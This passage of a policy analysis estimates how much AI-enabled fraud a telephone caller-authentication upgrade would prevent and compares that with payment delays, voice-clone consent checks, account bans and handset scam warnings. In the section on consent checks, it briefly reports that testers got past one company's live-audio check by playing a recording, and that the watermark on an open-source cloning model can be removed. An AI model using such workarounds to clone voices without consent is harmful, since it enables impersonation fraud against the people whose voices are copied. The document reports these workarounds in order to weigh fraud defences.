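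All these figures leave out most victims. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8 per cent of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, but the FTC estimates their true losses at $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The agency says the scale of underreporting "is not well understood", especially for large losses (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*). Because the range is so wide, it is safer to estimate the share of fraud an upgrade could prevent than the amount of money it could save.

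### What the FBI's AI count includes

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of all losses.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
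| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All types | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Calls from a relative in apparent distress, as in the example of the mother and daughter, fall under romance and confidence fraud. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these calls, or 0.6 per cent of all reported losses to AI-related fraud. Investment fraud accounts for 71 per cent. According to the FBI, criminals running investment schemes use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to make videos of celebrities endorsing a fake investment.

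The $5 million is probably far too low, because a victim has to suspect AI to mention it. Bhatti and colleagues found that most listeners mistook 75 per cent of the AI clips for human voices. But most listeners also mistook 62.5 per cent of the human recordings for AI, so some victims may blame AI for a call that a person made. The total may also include losses to fake "AI trading" products that used no AI.

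The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment losses shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved, but the gap could also exist because most of those scammers didn't use AI.

Raza argues that voice-clone fraud against companies is hidden in the figures for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a payment. One case can also distort the count. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call on which every other participant was synthetic. That is close to the FBI's total for AI-related business email compromise in 2025, and a signed telephone number would not have affected the Arup fraud.

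The Consumer Federation of America puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both this figure and the federation's estimate for all online crime are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have allowed for victims who never complained but not for those who complained without realising that AI was involved.

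No public source combines data on how fraudsters contact victims with data on their use of AI. The FTC's figures on contact methods do not separate out AI, and the FBI's AI figures do not show how the criminal reached the victim.

### A simple estimate

The share of AI-enabled losses that an upgrade would prevent can be written as

prevented share = c × f × v × e.

- c is the share of AI-enabled losses that start on the legacy channel
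- f is the share of those that need a false number
- v is the share of those calls that would newly arrive with a usable check
- e is the share of checked calls that the telephone company then blocks or the recipient disbelieves.

With invented values of 0.4 for c and 0.5 for each of the others, the result is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5 per cent.

The available data on c do not isolate AI-enabled fraud. Moving calls to IP does not protect SMS, so c includes only calls, which account for a 0.2 share of the FTC's losses with a listed contact method. The FBI's categories suggest a lower figure. Even if every AI-related tech support, government impersonation, phishing and distress scam had begun with a call, these would make up only about 5 per cent of AI-related losses. Some investment scams also begin with a call, but the FBI says the cryptocurrency schemes that dominate the category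 typically start with a text, a social media contact, an advertisement or a dating app. But c could rise as AI makes calling cheaper. Bhatti and colleagues cite experiments in which an automated caller persuaded many people to give up sensitive information.

Nobody seems to have measured f. According to the FTC, impostor scams accounted for $3.5 billion, or 22 per cent, of reported losses in 2025. But these scams arrive on every channel, and many impostors don't need a false number. A fake bank employee can call from any unfamiliar number, whereas a scammer imitating a daughter's voice gains a lot if the phone displays her name. Broadband Breakfast's *How to Fight Back Against Fraudulent Robocalls* (2026) reports that Josh Bercu, who runs the Industry Traceback Group, said in July 2026 that some bad callers now get real numbers and the right to use them. Their calls pass authentication, which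 suggests that f is falling.

TransNexus's data allow a rough estimate of v. In August 2026, 45 per cent of calls arrived unsigned, so v would be about 0.45 if scam calls took the same routes as other calls and every new signature were useful. Many new signatures would not be useful, because a call from abroad may get only a C-level attestation. But v could also be higher, because a missing signature becomes more suspicious as more legitimate calls are signed.

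The evidence is weakest for e. In Ofcom's survey, people were somewhat less likely to say they would answer a call from a withheld number than one from an unfamiliar mobile number. That difference implies that e would be about 0.3 if telephone companies hid scammers' numbers, but the survey asked only how people intended to respond to calls from strangers. Automatic blocking could be more effective than hiding the number, and an on-screen warning could be less effective. Bhatti and colleagues cite a study in which people often complied with scam callers even after expressing suspicion.

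| Assumptions | c | f | v | e | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented starting values | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0% |
| Calls' share of FTC losses | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Few scammers need a false number | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| Share of calls now unsigned | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Ofcom's survey answers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.0% |
| All the available figures, with f still a guess | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.4% |
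| Low c and low f | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| Nearly everything goes well | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 29% |

An upgrade seems most likely to prevent at most a few per cent of AI-enabled losses. To prevent even a tenth of them with c at 0.2, the other three terms would have to average about 0.8, and nothing published supports values that high for all three.

Five per cent of the FBI's $893 million is about $45 million a year, and 1.4 per cent is about $12 million. By NTCA's numbers, the upgrade would cost rural companies alone roughly $31.5 million a year, so AI-enabled fraud on its own is a weak reason to replace the switches. But a signature works the same way whether a person or a machine is speaking. If the values of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.3 also hold for ordinary phone scams, the upgrade would prevent about $74 million of the $1.1 billion that Americans reported losing through calls,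 not counting losses that victims never reported.

### Fraud that moves to another channel

These results are too high if scammers change their methods in response. If a share d of the prevented losses reappears elsewhere, the net reduction is the original result multiplied by 1 − d. If d is 0.5, the 5 per cent reduction becomes 2.5 per cent.

After the American chip-card rule and Britain's measures against scam calls, the targeted kind of fraud fell while other kinds grew. This suggests that d can be large, but neither case shows how much fraud moved from one kind to another.

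After an upgrade, telephone scammers may be able to stay on the network by renting numbers instead of spoofing them. Renting works better for a scammer posing as a bank employee than for one posing as a woman's daughter, because the mother would not recognise the new number. An upgrade would therefore probably reduce impersonation of people the victim knows more than impersonation of banks.

### Checks before someone clones a voice

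Voice-cloning companies can act before any call takes place. In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six companies' products. To clone a voice from publicly available audio with ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT or Speechify, its researchers only had to confirm that they had the right to do so. Descript asked for a recorded statement of consent. Resemble AI required live audio for a user's first clone, but the researchers got around this by playing a recording from a computer.

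A voice-cloning company could check consent better by asking the speaker to read a randomly chosen sentence, which an old recording would not contain, and comparing the voice with the sample. The scammer who used the daughter's video would then need her help, or a clone from a less careful company to read the sentence. The check would take honest customers perhaps a minute. It would exclude some legitimate uses, such as restoring the voice of someone who can no longer speak, unless the company offered another way to prove consent.

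Changes since then have not stopped people from cloning voices without consent. ElevenLabs decided to mark all its audio, which helps people identify a clone afterwards but doesn't show that the speaker consented. In May 2025 Resemble AI released Chatterbox, a voice-cloning model that anyone can run. Chatterbox marks its output by default, but users who run the code themselves can remove that step, and no company checks whose voice they copy. Consent checks at every commercial service would still stop careless and inexperienced scammers, though nobody seems to have measured how many scammers fit that description.

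### Account bans

AI developers also close the accounts of customers they catch using their systems for fraud. ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the fake Biden recording within days, but after the calls had gone out. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered romance scammers several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts linked to scam operations apparently based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

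Banning scammers from AI services can hinder the investment and romance scams that make up most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, which telephone signatures mostly can't do. The developer sees the scammer's requests directly, so a ban can work whether the scammer contacts victims by call, text or WhatsApp. But a banned customer can open another account or run a model on his own computer. The developers' reports describe cases but do not estimate how much money the bans saved. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them.

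### Scam warnings on the handset

Telephone companies can see calling patterns but generally not what people say. Broadband Breakfast reported this point from John Nelson, a telecoms lawyer on the same panel as Bercu. A phone can analyse the conversation itself without sending the audio elsewhere.

Google's Scam Detection on Pixel phones listens for patterns typical of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee asking for an urgent transfer, and warns the user during the call. Because it looks for signs of a scam rather than a synthetic voice, it can also catch human scammers and need not flag a clinic's automated receptionist. Its accuracy does not depend on whether the call crossed a TDM link.

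When Google launched the feature widely in 2025, it was off by default for calls and beeped to tell both people that it was running. Google also excluded calls from the user's contacts to protect private conversations. A scammer who spoofs the daughter's number could avoid the check, because the phone would treat him as a contact. A signature that reached the phone intact would help it decide when it could safely skip the check.

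Evidence of the benefit is thin. In a 2025 YouGov survey that Google commissioned, Android users were 58 per cent more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the past week. The figure covers texts, not calls, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Google does not seem to have published how many scam calls the software catches or how many legitimate calls it flags. Bhatti and colleagues cite research showing that people misunderstand what such tools do, and that older adults worry that they will tire of warnings.

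### Payment delays

A bank can interrupt a fraud after every earlier safeguard has failed. Delaying a payment works whether the fraud came by call, social media or email, and it gives the mother time to reach her daughter. British banks may hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. Since October 2025, major banks in Singapore have rejected online transfers or held them for 24 hours if they would quickly take more than half the balance of an account containing at least S$50,000.

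Time matters for recovering money. When victims report a transfer quickly, the FBI can ask banks to freeze it, and in 2024 it froze $561.6 million of the $848.4 million it pursued this way, or 66 per cent. This suggests that banks can often still freeze money for a while after a transfer if someone reports the fraud. The rate doesn't show how much a general delay on transfers would save, because it covers only cases the FBI thought worth pursuing.

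Cryptocurrency is the main gap. It featured in $659 million, or 74 per cent, of the AI-related losses the FBI recorded, and payments are hard to reverse once they leave an exchange. Many victims first move money from a bank to an exchange, so the bank can intervene at that point, but the victim may insist the transfer is a genuine investment. Scammers coach victims on what to say. Delaying transfers also holds up honest customers, such as someone who has to pay a deposit on a flat that day.

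Even so, payment delays could apply to much more AI-enabled fraud than caller authentication could. If delays covered half of all AI-enabled losses and stopped half of those, they would prevent 25 per cent of the total. If they worked only on payments that didn't involve cryptocurrency, at the same rates, they would prevent about 7 per cent. These rates are invented, as were the values in the first estimate for telephone signatures. But delays can work even when the fraud doesn't involve a false number, and they don't require any other company to replace a telephone switch.

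The FBI has also had some success warning people while a fraud is under way. It says Operation Level Up, which looks for victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. The FBI calculated this itself, and some victims might have stopped paying anyway. But the figure is many times the estimated savings from a telephone upgrade, and this type of fraud accounts for most known AI-related losses.

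### Should the upgrade come first?

Supporters of the upgrade can argue that multiplying four shares leaves out other uses of the infrastructure. Signatures that stay intact along the route help with tracing and blocking, and one traceback can end thousands of calls. Later checks also need the same path. Joel Bernstein of Somos, a company that manages telephone numbers, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that the industry should give each vetted caller a cryptographic token showing the right to use a number. If that token travelled in the call request, a TDM link would remove it too.

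This argument is sound for tracing and for future services, but it depends on what companies do with the information. Better signatures would not have stopped the carriers that ignored repeated tracebacks of SK Teleco's scam calls. The full benefits might not arrive until the end of 2028 or later under the FCC's proposed deadline.

One argument for spending the money elsewhere is that much fraud begins outside the telephone network. Americans reported losing more to scams that began on Facebook alone, about $794 million, than to those that began by text or by email. Most AI-related losses come from investment schemes, which often run through social media and messaging apps, and criminals can get around authentication by renting real numbers. Payment holds and action by the platforms can reach those schemes within months, but they have to be repeated for every new trick, whereas a switch has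 to be replaced only once.

The evidence favours payment holds, warnings to people already being defrauded, and action against scammers' accounts as ways to reduce AI-enabled losses over the next few years. Scam detection on phones looks promising but needs published error rates. The upgrade is still worth pursuing because it would benefit all telephone users, and it is most urgent on routes where old tandem switches strip other companies' signatures.

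Telephone companies pay for switches, banks for payment holds and AI companies for consent checks, so money saved on one does not automatically go to another. Regulators still have to choose what to enforce first, and governments what to subsidise. A government with a fixed sum to spend on AI-enabled fraud would probably prevent more of it by helping banks and police intervene before the money leaves than by buying telephone switches.
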